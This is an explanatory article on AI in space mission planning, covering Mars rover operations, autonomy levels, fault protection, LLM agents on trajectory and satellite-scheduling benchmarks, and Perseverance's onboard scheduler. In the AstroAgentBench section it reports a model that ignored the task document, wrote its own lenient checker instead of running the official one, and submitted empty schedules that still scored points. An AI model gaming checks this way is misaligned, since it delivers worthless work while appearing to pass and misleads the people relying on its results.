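# Using AI to plan and run space missions: gains and reliability

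## What does running a space mission involve, and which parts can AI take over?

Space agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to plan missions, schedule a spacecraft's activities, steer it, sort its data and diagnose its faults. In this field the term covers software ranging from decades-old scheduling programs to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Some of this software runs in control rooms on Earth, where engineers can check its output, while some runs on the spacecraft and acts before anyone on Earth knows what it has done. How much can sensibly run on board depends on how a mission works from day to day. NASA's Perseverance rover, which has been on Mars since February 2021, is a good example.

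### From first calculations to daily commands

Every mission begins with mission analysis, in which analysts calculate trajectories, fuel, visibility and timing to find out whether the mission is possible. At the European Space Agency (ESA), this work often starts years before launch, and some of the missions studied never get past the study phase, according to *AMAT* (2026), an ESA article on the agency's trajectory software. Scientists ask to fly past a certain moon or through a plume, and the analysts look for a path that does it. The path to Saturn is never direct, so they string together flybys of other planets. Analysts also weigh fuel, the orbits within reach, the launcher's capacity, the available ground stations, the complexity of operations and the expected lifetime, according to ESA's *The life of a mission*. At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), they also work out contact times,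 periods in shadow and delta-v, the total change of speed that the engines must supply, according to DLR's *Mission Analysis*. This work is heavy computation with a fairly clear measure of success, which makes it an obvious place to try AI.

After that, the schedule depends on launch opportunities, which for Mars come only every 26 months, according to *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (Masood, Gupta and Vasisht, 2026). To put a spacecraft into orbit around another planet, a flight dynamics team works out exactly when, in what direction and for how long to fire the engine. An independent group double-checks every calculation, according to ESA's *What we do*.

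When Perseverance arrived at Mars, its onboard navigation system chose the landing spot. The system picked one several kilometers from the ancient river delta that the scientists most wanted to see, because the ground near the delta was hazardous. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* that the rover later had to drive 5 kilometers as a result. The team works at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA.

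Since then the mission has run on a daily loop. It starts with telemetry, the measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth about its own state. The rover stores its data until an orbiter passes overhead and relays them to Earth, where engineers judge whether the last plan worked. *COCPIT*, a paper by Deliz, Connell and colleagues on the rover's planning software, describes a look-ahead plan that covers the coming three to five sols (a sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes). Each day the team takes the next sol or sols from that plan and fills in the details.

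NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, by a student who takes notes for the planning team, follows one such shift, which lasts about six hours from the kickoff meeting to the finished notes. At kickoff, the team reviews the previous Martian day. It then spends about two hours picking targets, moving photographs to times with suitable light, and pushing less important work to another day. By the next meeting, the team has usually heard that yesterday's plan ran properly. It checks that the rover will have enough power left at the end of the day and will send back the data needed for the next decision first. After a last review, the plan is final. Engineers turn it into command sequences and check these against the flight rules, which protect the rover. Drivers may simulate a complicated maneuver up to 20 times before they are satisfied, according to Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate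 the Red Planet*.

The team then sends the commands from Earth, a step called the uplink. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language* explains that the team reserves time on the Deep Space Network, NASA's set of giant antennas in California, Spain and Australia. One antenna must point at Mars so that the signal arrives just as the rover wakes and turns its own antenna toward Earth. The robotics engineers alone contribute hundreds or thousands of commands on nearly every sol. The rover carries them out with nobody watching, and the team sees the result hours later.

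### Why nobody steers from Earth

When JPL sent Perseverance its commands for two drives in December 2025, Mars was 362 million kilometers away, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Radio travels at the speed of light, so the one-way delay was

362,000,000 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 1,208 seconds ≈ 20 minutes.

A picture from the rover is therefore 20 minutes old when a driver sees it, and the driver's response takes another 20 minutes to get back. Perseverance covers about 98 meters an hour when it navigates for itself. If its camera recorded a boulder and the driver reacted instantly, the rover would still travel about 66 meters before the command to stop arrived. It could instead move one meter at a time and wait for approval, but at 40 minutes a step it would cover less than 40 meters in a sol. On December 10, 2025, it drove 246 meters in two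 and a half hours. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls the "joy-sticking" of a rover impossible. The delay varies between about 3 and 22 minutes as the planets move, and even 3 minutes is too long for driving it live from Earth.

All of this requires an open radio link, which is usually unavailable. The Mars rovers get roughly a dozen relay contacts a week, according to Masood and colleagues. Without a relay, Perseverance can send only hundreds of bits per second directly to Earth. When the Sun lies between the two planets, it can block communication for up to two weeks. Spacecraft near Earth avoid the delay but still have to wait for a ground station. NASA's SPHEREx telescope, in Earth orbit, sends down its data in several passes of about 5 minutes each on a typical day, and its team generates commands twice a week, according to *The SPHEREx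 Satellite Mission* (2025). *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes a NASA observatory that operates largely on its own between a few scheduled contacts a week.

The link also has limited bandwidth. HiRISE, a camera on NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, can collect 28 gigabits in six seconds, but the orbiter needs more than an hour to send that much data to Earth, even at its highest reported rate. A person or a program therefore has to choose which data to send.

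Power limits how much of that decision-making a spacecraft can do. Masood and colleagues calculate that a satellite in Mars orbit with a 5-kilowatt computer would need roughly 70 to 110 square meters of solar panels and more than 20 square meters of radiator to shed the heat. On the Martian surface, accumulating dust ended the missions of the solar-powered Opportunity rover and InSight lander.

Spacecraft computers are slow, too. Both active NASA rovers on Mars use the RAD750, a 2001 processor that runs at no more than 200 megahertz, about the speed of a mid-1990s desktop PC, according to Tech Times' *NASA's New Radiation-Hardened Chip* (2026). Engineers accept the slow speed because the old chips withstand high-energy particles, which cause errors in electronics. NASA's *Hello Universe* reports that a radiation-hardened replacement, in tests at JPL since February 2026, appears to perform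 500 times as well as the current chips. Until such processors fly, most deep-space computers will be poorly suited to running large neural networks.

No technician can reach a spacecraft at Mars to replace a failed part. Engineers can repair software from Earth. For example, an update in the fall of 2021 fixed a known bug that had stopped Perseverance several times. But updates have to be sent by radio, so a fault that disables the radio also prevents engineers from sending a repair.

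### Four kinds of AI, on the ground and on board

The kinds of AI in spaceflight differ most usefully in how they reach a decision, because that determines how anyone can check them.

Search-based planners and schedulers work from an explicit model that lists each activity, how long it takes, how much energy it uses and what must come before it. Suppose a rover has to drive, photograph a cliff in sunlight and finish before an orbiter passes at 15:00. The program puts the drive first, finds that the cliff would then be in shade, tries the photographs first instead, and continues until it meets every constraint or runs out of arrangements. An engineer can trace why the program placed each activity where it did. But if the model is wrong, for example because a drive takes twice as long as predicted, even a flawless search produces a bad schedule. *Ice Giants Pre-Decadal Survey Mission Study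 Report* (2025) lists ASPEN, a planner for the European comet mission Rosetta, among the planners of this kind used on the ground, and Perseverance now carries one onboard.

Engineers build a learned classifier or detector by training a neural network instead of writing rules by hand. They show it many labeled examples, such as images of rock and of sand, and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. For a new image, the network produces a label and a score, and the engineers decide how high the score must be before the spacecraft reacts. Lowering this threshold catches more real hazards but also causes more false alarms. The network can also give a wrong label a high score when the terrain is unlike anything in its examples, so it helps to be able to retrain it after launch. *MANTLE* (2026) proposes leaving one large general network unchanged on board and sending up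 small add-ons for particular tasks, each between kilobytes and megabytes in size.

A learned controller operates the hardware directly. It repeatedly takes in the spacecraft's measured state, such as its orientation and rate of spin, and sends a command to a thruster or wheel, often many times a second. Engineers usually train it in simulation, either by trial and error with a numerical reward or by having it imitate a slower, exact method. It produces no written plan that people can read before the thruster fires, so confidence in it has to come from testing, from mathematical proof about its behavior, or from a simpler program that can override it.

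An LLM agent is a large language model that works in repeated steps. It writes text or code, runs the code or calls another tool, reads the result and revises. LLM agents are attractive because they can use images, manuals and loosely worded instructions that nobody has turned into a formal model. People can read what an agent produces, but fluent text can hide a physical error, so it is important to use a plan checker, a separate program that tests a plan against the physical and operational constraints. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the waypoints for the December 2025 drives on Earth, and JPL ran the commands through a simulated rover before the drives.

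Where the software runs matters as much as what kind it is. If software on the ground makes a mistake and someone catches it, the mission only loses some time. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, says in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that the agency uses generative AI to comb through documents, simulations and telemetry, and that humans have the final say in settings with little margin for error. But a bad command that the reviewers miss will still run on the spacecraft. Nobody reviews the actions of onboard software before they happen, so engineers have to do the checking in advance, largely by restricting what the software may do.

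European engineers have a scale for how much they hand over. ECSS, the body through which ESA, national agencies and industry write common standards, defines four levels for the execution of routine operations in ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025):

| Level | How the mission runs | What the spacecraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Under control from the ground, in real time | Run stored commands for safety only |
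| E2 | From a plan made on the ground | Store commands and release them at set times |
| E3 | Adaptively | Respond to events and run onboard procedures |
| E4 | Toward goals | Replan its own activities to reach a goal |

The scale measures how much is delegated to the spacecraft, not how advanced the AI is. A search-based planner without any learning can operate at E4. An LLM agent that drafts a schedule in a control room leaves the spacecraft at E2 if the spacecraft only runs the commands at their scheduled times. In every case, the standard requires that ground control can switch each autonomous function on and off.

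### Fault protection and safe mode

Fault protection is a form of autonomy much older than the current interest in AI. It is onboard software, with some supporting hardware, that detects dangerous conditions and responds without waiting for instructions from Earth. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) gives the example of a short circuit. When the power stays below a set level for a set time, the hardware disconnects everything inessential and alerts the command computer, which starts a recovery. The delay guards against false alarms, and ECSS likewise forbids a response to a single reading.

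The usual response to a serious fault is safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft stops its activities, keeps itself powered and warm, and waits for instructions. JPL asks that a spacecraft be able to stay in this state for about two weeks. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends the longest communications blackout behind the Sun plus 10 days, which is more than three weeks for Mars. People on the ground handle the recovery and can take their time over the diagnosis, but the mission loses science in the meantime.

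Safe mode works because a spacecraft that is coasting or standing still can usually wait for help. A lander halfway through its descent would fall if it stopped what it was doing. A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right moment to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it, and if the engine stays off, it flies past. Controllers on Earth can't respond in time, because a report and a reply take about six minutes even when Mars is at its nearest. JPL's design principles class such events as mission-critical, and include an ordinary course correction only if it cannot be delayed.

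During critical events such as a capture burn, JPL's 1995 guidance reverses the usual priorities and ranks completing the event above the safety of the spacecraft. Fault protection must try to finish the event even if the computer restarts. ECSS does not allow any planned operation, even a critical one, to require ground operators to block safe mode. In practice the two approaches overlap, because ECSS also wants small faults handled locally, for instance by switching to a backup unit, and reserves safe mode for threats to the whole system. They differ when local fixes fail during a burn. JPL's order seems better for a one-time capture burn, because missing the planet loses the mission even if the spacecraft is healthy.

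### Reliability, verification and validation

Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Small differences in daily reliability compound over a long mission. If a scheduler works on 99 percent of days and its failures are independent, the chance of 100 good days in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent; at 99.9 percent it is about 90 percent. Such a figure means little without a definition of failure. The same failure rate is also more serious in a landing system, where a failure destroys the spacecraft, than in a scheduler whose failures put the spacecraft in safe mode for a few days.

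Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means showing that it does what the mission needs, including where the requirements are incomplete. Verma and colleagues describe an example from 2022, when planners told the Perseverance rover to stop if its wheels slipped by more than 60 percent. While crossing a sand ripple it had crossed four months earlier, the rover measured 65.5 percent slip and stopped 20 meters into a planned 200-meter drive. The software had met its requirement, but whether 60 percent was the right limit for that sand was a question of validation. The planners needed two more attempts, loosening the limits each time, to get the rover across.

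## Can AI design a trajectory or mission plan that works?

A trajectory works if the spacecraft can fly it with its engine and fuel and it meets every condition of the mission. The Global Trajectory Optimization Competition, which ESA started in 2005, gives engineers and mathematicians about four weeks to find the best trajectories for a very hard problem. In 2023 the organizers of the 12th edition (GTOC 12), at Tsinghua University, asked teams to plan a fleet of mining ships that would launch from 2035 and bring home as much material as possible by 2050. The teams had to choose the ships' targets from 60,000 asteroids.

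### What a plan has to satisfy

The rules, as del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues set them out in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), are strict. A ship may weigh at most 3,000 kilograms at launch and may leave Earth at no more than 6 kilometers per second relative to the planet. At an asteroid it has to match the asteroid's position to within 1,000 kilometers and its velocity to within 1 meter per second. It must never come closer to the Sun than 0.3 times the Earth's distance. Between these events the ship moves according to

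dv/dt = −μ r/|r|³ + (T/m) α,

where r is its position relative to the Sun, v its velocity, μ the strength of the Sun's gravity, T the thrust, m the ship's mass and α the direction of the thrust. The electric engine delivers at most 0.6 newtons. For a full ship that is an acceleration of 0.6 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0002 meters per second squared, or about 17 meters per second after a whole day of thrusting. So the engine has to run for months, and the plan must give its direction and strength for all of that time.

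Teams must also choose which asteroids to visit, in what order and with which ship. The scoring makes these choices depend on one another. An asteroid yields 10 kilograms per year of mining, so it is better to drop off mining machines early and collect them late. The number of ships allowed grows with the average load M that each brings home, as 2 × e^(0.004M), up to 100. A fleet averaging 500 kilograms may have 14 ships, while one averaging 800 may have 49. A poor choice of asteroids therefore reduces the number of ships a team may use as well as its cargo.

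A plan for observing the Earth must meet different conditions. A satellite with the right sensor must take each photograph within a time window, while the target is in view at an acceptable angle. The satellite also needs time to turn between targets. If it can turn at 1 degree per second and takes 10 seconds to reach that rate and 10 to stop, a 30-degree turn takes 40 seconds. The vibrations must then settle before it can take the next photograph. Turning and imaging also drain the battery, so a photograph that would be possible by itself may be impossible after five others.

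### How conventional optimizers search

Engineers have automated much of this search without any language model. They usually test huge numbers of routes with simplified physics, throw out the hopeless ones, and refine the rest with a more exact model. *Global Optimization Framework for Automated Low-Thrust Gravity-Assist Trajectory Design* (2026) describes a program of this type. It needs only the mission sequence and spacecraft specifications, and it found a route to Mercury with nine planetary flybys, modeled on the European-Japanese mission BepiColombo.

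Most of the mathematical difficulty lies in the refinement step. One approach, the indirect method, starts from conditions that any optimal trajectory has to satisfy. These conditions add auxiliary variables, called costates, that determine the best thrust at each moment. The costates' starting values determine the whole flight, but they aren't known in advance, so the optimizer guesses them, simulates the flight, measures how far the spacecraft misses its target, and corrects the guess. Engineers call this shooting. If the first guess is bad, the corrections don't lead to a solution, and Huang (2026) explains in *HELIOS* that the chance of a random guess being good enough falls exponentially with the number of unknowns. Beyond about 20 unknowns, trying again with new random guesses often fails. A common remedy is to solve an easier version first, in which the thrust varies smoothly, and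 then change it step by step into the real problem, in which the engine is either on or off.

The direct approach divides the flight into time steps and treats the position, velocity and thrust at each step as unknowns. Many teams then use sequential convex programming (SCP). A set of permitted positions is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Solvers are fast and dependable when all of a problem's constraints are convex. Staying within 100 meters of another satellite is a convex constraint, but staying at least 30 meters away from it isn't, because a straight line between two permitted points on opposite sides passes through the forbidden sphere.

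SCP gets around this by starting from a guessed path. If the guess puts the spacecraft 40 meters in front of the satellite, at x = 40, SCP replaces the sphere with the flat plane that touches it at x = 30 and requires only that x be at least 30. It solves this easier problem, calculates new planes from the improved path, and repeats until the path stops changing. The final path usually stays on the same side of the obstacle as the guess, even if going around the other side would use less fuel.

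So both approaches need a good starting point. A neural network can supply one, and engineers have tried this on the International Space Station. But for long flights with weak engines, such as those of NASA's Dawn and Psyche missions, trajectories are so hard to work out that spacecraft still rely on the ground for each new one, according to *Neural Costate Guidance for Autonomous Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Generation* (2026).

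An optimizer also depends on an engineer, who has to turn "stay clear of the solar panels" into an inequality, decide when it applies, write it in code and notice if the answer looks wrong. LLM agents could take over some of this work. The agent reads the task, writes a program that searches for a plan, and revises it until the plan checker, which recalculates the physics, reports no violations. But the agent may also exploit a gap in the checker.

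### The asteroid-mining problem

Del Campo and colleagues tried this loop on GTOC 12. They adapted AIDE, an agent for data-science contests that keeps a tree of program versions and branches from the most promising one, and used the competition's official validator to check its plans. They also installed astrodynamics libraries, told the agent to fix one error at a time, and warned it about mistakes they had already seen, such as mixed units.

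The agent never produced a solution that passed the validator. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, wrote 100 first drafts. The team let the agent debug 50 of them up to five times each, then gave the 20 best up to 20 rounds each. After reading more than 600 of these rounds, the team found that inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most damaging errors. The agent mixed kilometers with meters and days with seconds, or combined the problem's units with the different default units of a software library. Other trajectories violated their boundary conditions, meaning the ship did not meet its target at the right place and speed. The agent also kept adding an empty line to the end of the solution file, which crashed the validator.

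The agent's debugging made matters worse. In one typical case, it passed a distance in astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the Sun) to a routine that required kilometers, so the routine found no route. An engineer would print the numbers and see the mistake, but the agent repeatedly widened the launch window, as if it were too narrow. At other times it changed several unrelated things at once and introduced new errors while fixing an old one.

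Every model would have scored zero if only valid solutions counted, so the team also graded the strategies. Experts at the University of Auckland who had competed in GTOC 12 wrote 26 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a plan groups asteroids that are easy to reach from one another, or whether it places miners early and collects late. Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded 100 plans from each model. The average score rose from 9.3 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average at 21.2.

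Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own plans about the same marks as three other models gave them, so using a model as the judge is less of a problem here. But the judges differed a lot in strictness. GPT-5 gave its own plans an average of 10.8, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same plans 19.8. That gap is larger than the whole rise from 9.3 to 17.2, so the trend under a single judge is more informative than any one score. The rubric also measures only whether a plan mentions the right ideas. GPT-4 Turbo got 88 percent of the points for explaining how to estimate low-thrust transfers, which did not require calculating one.

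All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the debugging experiments used only one of them. Weaknesses like mixed-up units and clumsy debugging have also shrunk quickly as models have become better at programming. The study is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do in late 2026, though it is still good evidence that a sound strategy doesn't guarantee a flyable trajectory.

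### Seven kinds of mission plan

A later test used newer agents and smaller problems, and most of the plans passed the checker. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems on 35 held-out cases, five from each of seven families of tasks. An agent system is a model together with the software that lets it read files and run programs. Each system had two hours per case on an eight-core computer, with libraries for orbital mechanics and optimization, and could run a plan checker any number of times.

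GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot's Kimi CLI each produced valid plans in all 35 cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 34, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code did so in 26, and MiniMax M2.7 did so in 23. Valid plans scored up to 100 points, depending on how much they achieved, and invalid or missing plans scored zero. The table compares the average scores of the best and worst agents with those of the best specialist solvers.

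| Task family | What the plan must do | Best agent | Worst agent | Best solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | Assign up to 1,970 imaging tasks to 20–28 satellites | 72.9 (GPT-5.4) | 36.4 | 76.0 |
| SatNet | Share out antenna time among about 300 requests in a week | 69.5 (GPT-5.4) | 37.5 | 61.6 |
| SPOT-5 | Choose the most valuable compatible photographs | 61.9 (GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6) | 37.5 | 60.9 |
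| Stereo imaging | Photograph targets from two or more angles | 68.9 (GPT-5.4) | 0.0 | 96.1 |
| Regional coverage | Cover regions with image strips | 73.2 (Kimi K2.6) | 17.7 | 86.4 |
| Revisit constellation | Design orbits so that no target waits too long | 76.5 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.0 | 71.0 |
| Relay constellation | Add satellites that carry messages between sites | 64.9 (GPT-5.4) | 0.0 | 61.8 |

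The best agent beat the solvers in four of the seven families. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a solver's method is fixed in advance, while a good agent looks for the bottleneck in each case and writes a search for it. In one relay case, an agent found that 55 moments of demand still had no connection and ranked new satellites only by how many of those moments they would serve. The clearest win was on SatNet, where the usual measure of unmet requests (lower is better) fell to 0.234, against 0.302 for a mathematical scheduler and 0.316 for a trained neural policy. But the scheduler and policy figures came from earlier publications, and none of the solvers' plans is certain to be the best possible. With five cases per family, the small leads on SPOT-5 and the relay task could easily be chance.

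The agent did much worse at stereo imaging. GPT-5.4 covered about 72 percent of the targets, compared with 97 percent for the best solver. A pair of photographs counts only if they overlap enough, show the target from suitably different angles, have a similar level of detail and were taken close enough in time. The agent therefore has to plan photographs in pairs, and each photograph must still obey the rules on turning and lighting.

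### Why a valid plan can be worthless

A worked example from the Earth observation tasks shows how the scoring treats a good plan. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a schedule that completed 1,415 of 1,947 imaging tasks. Some tasks matter more than others, and by weight the schedule completed 3,669 of 5,353 points, or 68.5 percent. The average task was done 1,071 seconds after it became available, in a plan lasting 43,200 seconds, and the satellites used 18,621 of a budget of 31,000 watt-hours. The score combines the weighted completion, the plain completion rate, the speed and the energy saved:

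100 × (0.45 × 0.6854 + 0.20 × 0.7268 + 0.20 × 0.9752 + 0.15 × 0.3993) ≈ 70.87.

Three of Claude Opus 4.6's other schedules scored between 73 and 75. The checker read the fifth file as an empty schedule, which was valid but scored zero. That one failure pulled the model's average down to 58.5 and put it behind the leaders on this task. Without it, the average would have been 73.1, about level with GPT-5.4.

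The empty schedule passed because nearly all the rules prohibit things. A satellite that takes no photographs never turns too fast, points in two directions at once or drains its battery. On regional coverage, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted five such schedules. They covered no ground but averaged 21.2 points, because the formula gives points for using few actions and keeping the batteries full. Of the 175 runs in the main experiment, 22 ended with an invalid plan and 16 with a valid plan that scored zero. Those 16 don't include the five empty regional schedules, which scored above zero.

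A capable model handed in five empty schedules. The short prompt told it to use the files in a certain folder. It read those files but skipped the main task document, and it made up its own answer format, with the wrong name for the satellite's roll angle. It then wrote its own checker, which accepted that format. The official checker was available, but the model didn't run it in any of the five cases. On the revisit task, the same model ran the official checker about 14 times per case, found that its orbit calculations were slightly off, corrected them, and got the best score of all.

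Running the checker doesn't help if it only tests for validity. Kimi K2.6 submitted five valid plans for stereo imaging and scored 0.25 out of 100. A sign error pointed its satellites to the left of their track instead of the right, so the images didn't overlap. When the researchers reversed the sign in two of the plans, coverage rose from about 2 to 89 percent in one and from 1 to 97 percent in the other. The researchers were partly at fault because the task description hadn't clearly stated which direction was positive. Real missions have ambiguous documents too, so a useful plan checker should report what a plan achieves as well as which rules it breaks.

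Some failures were easy to reduce. When the researchers added written advice on how to approach the task, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on regional coverage rose from 35.8 to 55.3. Even so, Wang and colleagues advise against relying directly on such agents in operations, and call for expert review, certified planning software and human authority over decisions.

### Dividing the work between a language model and an optimizer

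In both of these studies, the agent had to write most of the code itself, including the parts that engineers solved long ago. Several groups now use the language model only to interpret what the operator wants, and an established numerical optimizer computes the path. Because the language model doesn't write the equations of motion, it can't introduce unit errors into them, such as confusing kilometers with meters.

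*OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for rendezvous, in which one spacecraft approaches another to inspect or repair it. In one example, the spacecraft is ordered to drift toward the target, stay near it for one orbit and then withdraw ahead of it, all within five orbits and with fuel as the first priority. The language model enters the three maneuvers, the one-orbit stay, the time limit and the priority into a form and leaves everything else blank. Later stages may fill in the blanks but may not change the model's entries.

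A planning program then works through a map of permitted maneuvers. The map has five regions around the target and 13 types of maneuver, which can be combined into 49,350 plans of two or three steps. For this order, the planner chose 2.5 orbits for the approach and 1.5 for the withdrawal, which, with the one-orbit stay, adds up to exactly five. SCP then calculated the engine firings. It had to find a path that would keep the spacecraft out of a 30-meter safety zone for at least one orbit even if its engine failed along the way.

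The team tested the system on 300 commands in three sets of 100. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, filled in the form exactly right for 98 percent of the commands in each set. A conventional parser with handwritten rules got 92 percent on two sets but only 57 percent on the third, where the commands were in a clipped radio style that its rules did not cover. Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a computer with limited memory, got 75 percent on the first set. That rose to 88 percent when it revised its answers after a checking program flagged inconsistencies. Two revisions were enough because the remaining errors were misreadings that still produced a consistent form, so the checking program could not detect them.

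Those errors are the main weakness of this division of labor. With the handwritten parser, the system produced a flyable trajectory for 85 percent of the radio-style commands, but only 60 percent of the trajectories did what the command said. For the rest, the optimizer worked correctly but was solving the wrong problem.

Takubo and colleagues also tested how much the structure helps by asking the same GPT-5.6 Terra to propose the timings and waypoints directly, without the form or the map. It rarely met the operator's intent. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the model reached its 3,000-token limit and returned nothing on 45, 44 and 69 commands in the three sets of 100. A fairer comparison gave the model the form and the map but had it complete the whole plan at once. It then usually interpreted the command correctly, but its trajectories were less often the ones the operator would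 have preferred. The form seems to account for most of the improvement in interpreting commands, and the search for most of the improvement in trajectory quality.

OrbitTAMP can only combine maneuvers that its designers put on the map. *PLUTO* (Brosius, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more freedom by letting it write new constraints. The team first tried this in *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026). In PLUTO, an operator might ask the spacecraft to pass within 5 meters of a point 30 meters above the target, a third of the way through the flight, with no single maneuver above 2 millimeters per second. Claude Sonnet 5 writes each requirement as a small piece of code, states when it applies and labels it as convex or not. Fixed software does the rest, including the flat-plane approximation for constraints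 that aren't convex. The operator then sees the path and constraints in plots.

The team wrote 50 requests and first solved each by hand to make sure it had a solution. PLUTO returned a trajectory for all 50, and 47 of the trajectories met the request. Its mathematical formulation matched the team's in 45 cases. Two of the five mismatches were harmless, for example when the model treated a "corridor" as a cylinder and the team had meant a space between flat walls.

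Two of the three failures had the same cause. The request was for the spacecraft to stay on either side of a forbidden zone. An experienced engineer would pick a side, which gives a simple convex constraint. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to allow both sides, which made the problem non-convex, and the optimizer got stuck. In one of these runs, the model had considered the simple version and rejected it as not general enough. In the third failure, the model started with a correct constraint, ran into a difficulty and kept adding complications until the constraint was wrong.

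The optimizer stopped early on eight of the 50 requests, and those eight included all three bad trajectories. An operator who reviewed only those eight would have caught every failure in this test. However, that review would miss a wrong constraint that happens to be easy to solve, so the plots are still needed to catch that kind of error.

Huang leaves still more to the language model. In Huang's system, HELIOS, the model derives the optimality conditions for the indirect method and writes parts of the program that solves them, while the basic numerical routines stay fixed. Huang tried eight models on 11 problems, from a simple rendezvous to a solar sail. The best model's code compiled for all 11, and several of its trajectories agreed with known solutions. The models' total scores ranged from 250 to 905 points, and larger models generally did better. A symbolic algebra program checks the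 derivation and sends errors back to the model up to three times. For complicated cases such as the solar sail, the algebra can take too long, and HELIOS then uses the derivation unchecked. The language model also writes the equations of motion in these cases, so if it makes a mistake, the solver could converge on a trajectory that no real spacecraft could fly.

OrbitTAMP and PLUTO achieved their high success rates on easier problems than GTOC 12, so the results don't show that either system could solve it. Their test flights take place within a few hundred meters of a target, where the equations are much simpler, and there are no asteroids to choose from. OrbitTAMP's commands came from templates, and all of PLUTO's tests began from the same position. For rendezvous, though, the tests support using the language model to state the problem and software that engineers already trust to do the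 calculation.

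## What happens when a rover schedules its own day?

Engineers write a rover's plan hours before the rover runs it, so they have to guess how cold the motors will be, how long a drive will take and how much charge the battery will hold. If they guess wrong, a plan that passed every check on Earth can still waste part of the day on Mars. Since October 5, 2023, software on board Perseverance called the Onboard Planner has adjusted the schedule as actual conditions become known. It is part of a system that JPL calls Simple Planner, which also includes the tools the team uses on Earth. The Onboard Planner is a search-based scheduler, and JPL took eight years to get it from an approved proposal to daily use.

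### Why fixed schedules waste time and power

Earlier Mars rovers, and Perseverance for its first two and a half years, worked from a fixed list of commands. The team chose the start time of every activity, nap and period of heating. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes how an activity that runs long can cancel the next one and everything that depends on it, leaving the team to work out where the plan broke off. Planners therefore allowed so much time for each activity that fewer than one plan in 100 failed this way.

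Most activities finished early. On the Curiosity rover, they ended more than 20 percent early on average, and the rover then waited for the next activity's start time. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, puts the average at 28 percent.

A rover uses power even while it waits, and when Perseverance is awake, it uses energy faster than its nuclear generator supplies it, so it has to nap during the day to recharge. Motors and instruments must also be warm before they can run, and the heaters often wasted energy by running longer than necessary because planners assumed cold conditions as a precaution. Cautious energy forecasts can also lead planners to cut science before a plan starts. On Curiosity's sol 1170, the team canceled one instrument's task and shortened the weather measurements because the forecast showed too little charge in the battery.

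JPL engineers had wanted to fly a scheduler on Mars long before Perseverance. In 2007 they proposed two programs for the Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity: AEGIS, which picks out rocks for a closer look, and CASPER, a scheduler already running a NASA satellite in Earth orbit. The mission approved AEGIS and turned CASPER down, according to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and left it out. Risk may explain these decisions. If AEGIS picks a dull rock, the mission loses one observation, but a scheduler controls when the rover sleeps and heats itself, so a mistake could endanger the rover.

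Perseverance had a stronger case for an onboard scheduler than Curiosity because it had to collect rock samples and so needed to get more done per sol. Before the flight, mission planners estimated that a scheduler would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols, according to Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*. That is roughly 7 percent of the planned one and a half Martian years, or about 1,000 sols. JPL approved the project in August 2015 and hoped to start using the planner 90 days after landing. But it paused the project in April 2020 and did not resume it until May 2022, more than a year after the rover had landed.

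### How the planner builds a schedule

The team now sends the rover a plan file with up to 100 activities. The file lists each activity's priority, permitted start times, expected duration and energy use, and any heating it needs. The team can also set conditions, such as taking certain photographs only after the drive has finished. It marks some activities as optional and sets a minimum battery level.

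The planner takes a limited number of activities from this list, and adds more as the rover completes them. It starts with the activity that has the highest priority and goes through these steps:

1. It takes the range of start times that the team has permitted.
2. It removes the times that would break another limit. To do this, it keeps forecasts of battery charge, power use and other resources for the rest of the schedule, and checks the activity against each of them.
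3. It adds the heating. A cold morning requires a longer preheat than a warm afternoon, and two activities that need the same part warm can share one. To keep the calculation short, the planner treats the temperature as constant within blocks of 10 minutes.
4. It works out when the rover must wake up and when it can go back to sleep, and checks that the battery can support this.

If everything fits, the planner fixes the activity in place and moves on to the next. If not, it leaves the activity out of this version of the schedule.

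The planner never goes back to change an earlier choice (scheduling without backtracking), so it can drop an activity that would have fitted. Suppose the most important activity can run in the morning or the afternoon, and the planner gives it the morning. If the next activity can only run in the morning, the planner drops it, although moving the first to the afternoon would have made room for both. The planner can also waste energy. Hazelrig and colleagues say that the team taught operators to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity would start as early as permitted, even when a later start would need less heating.

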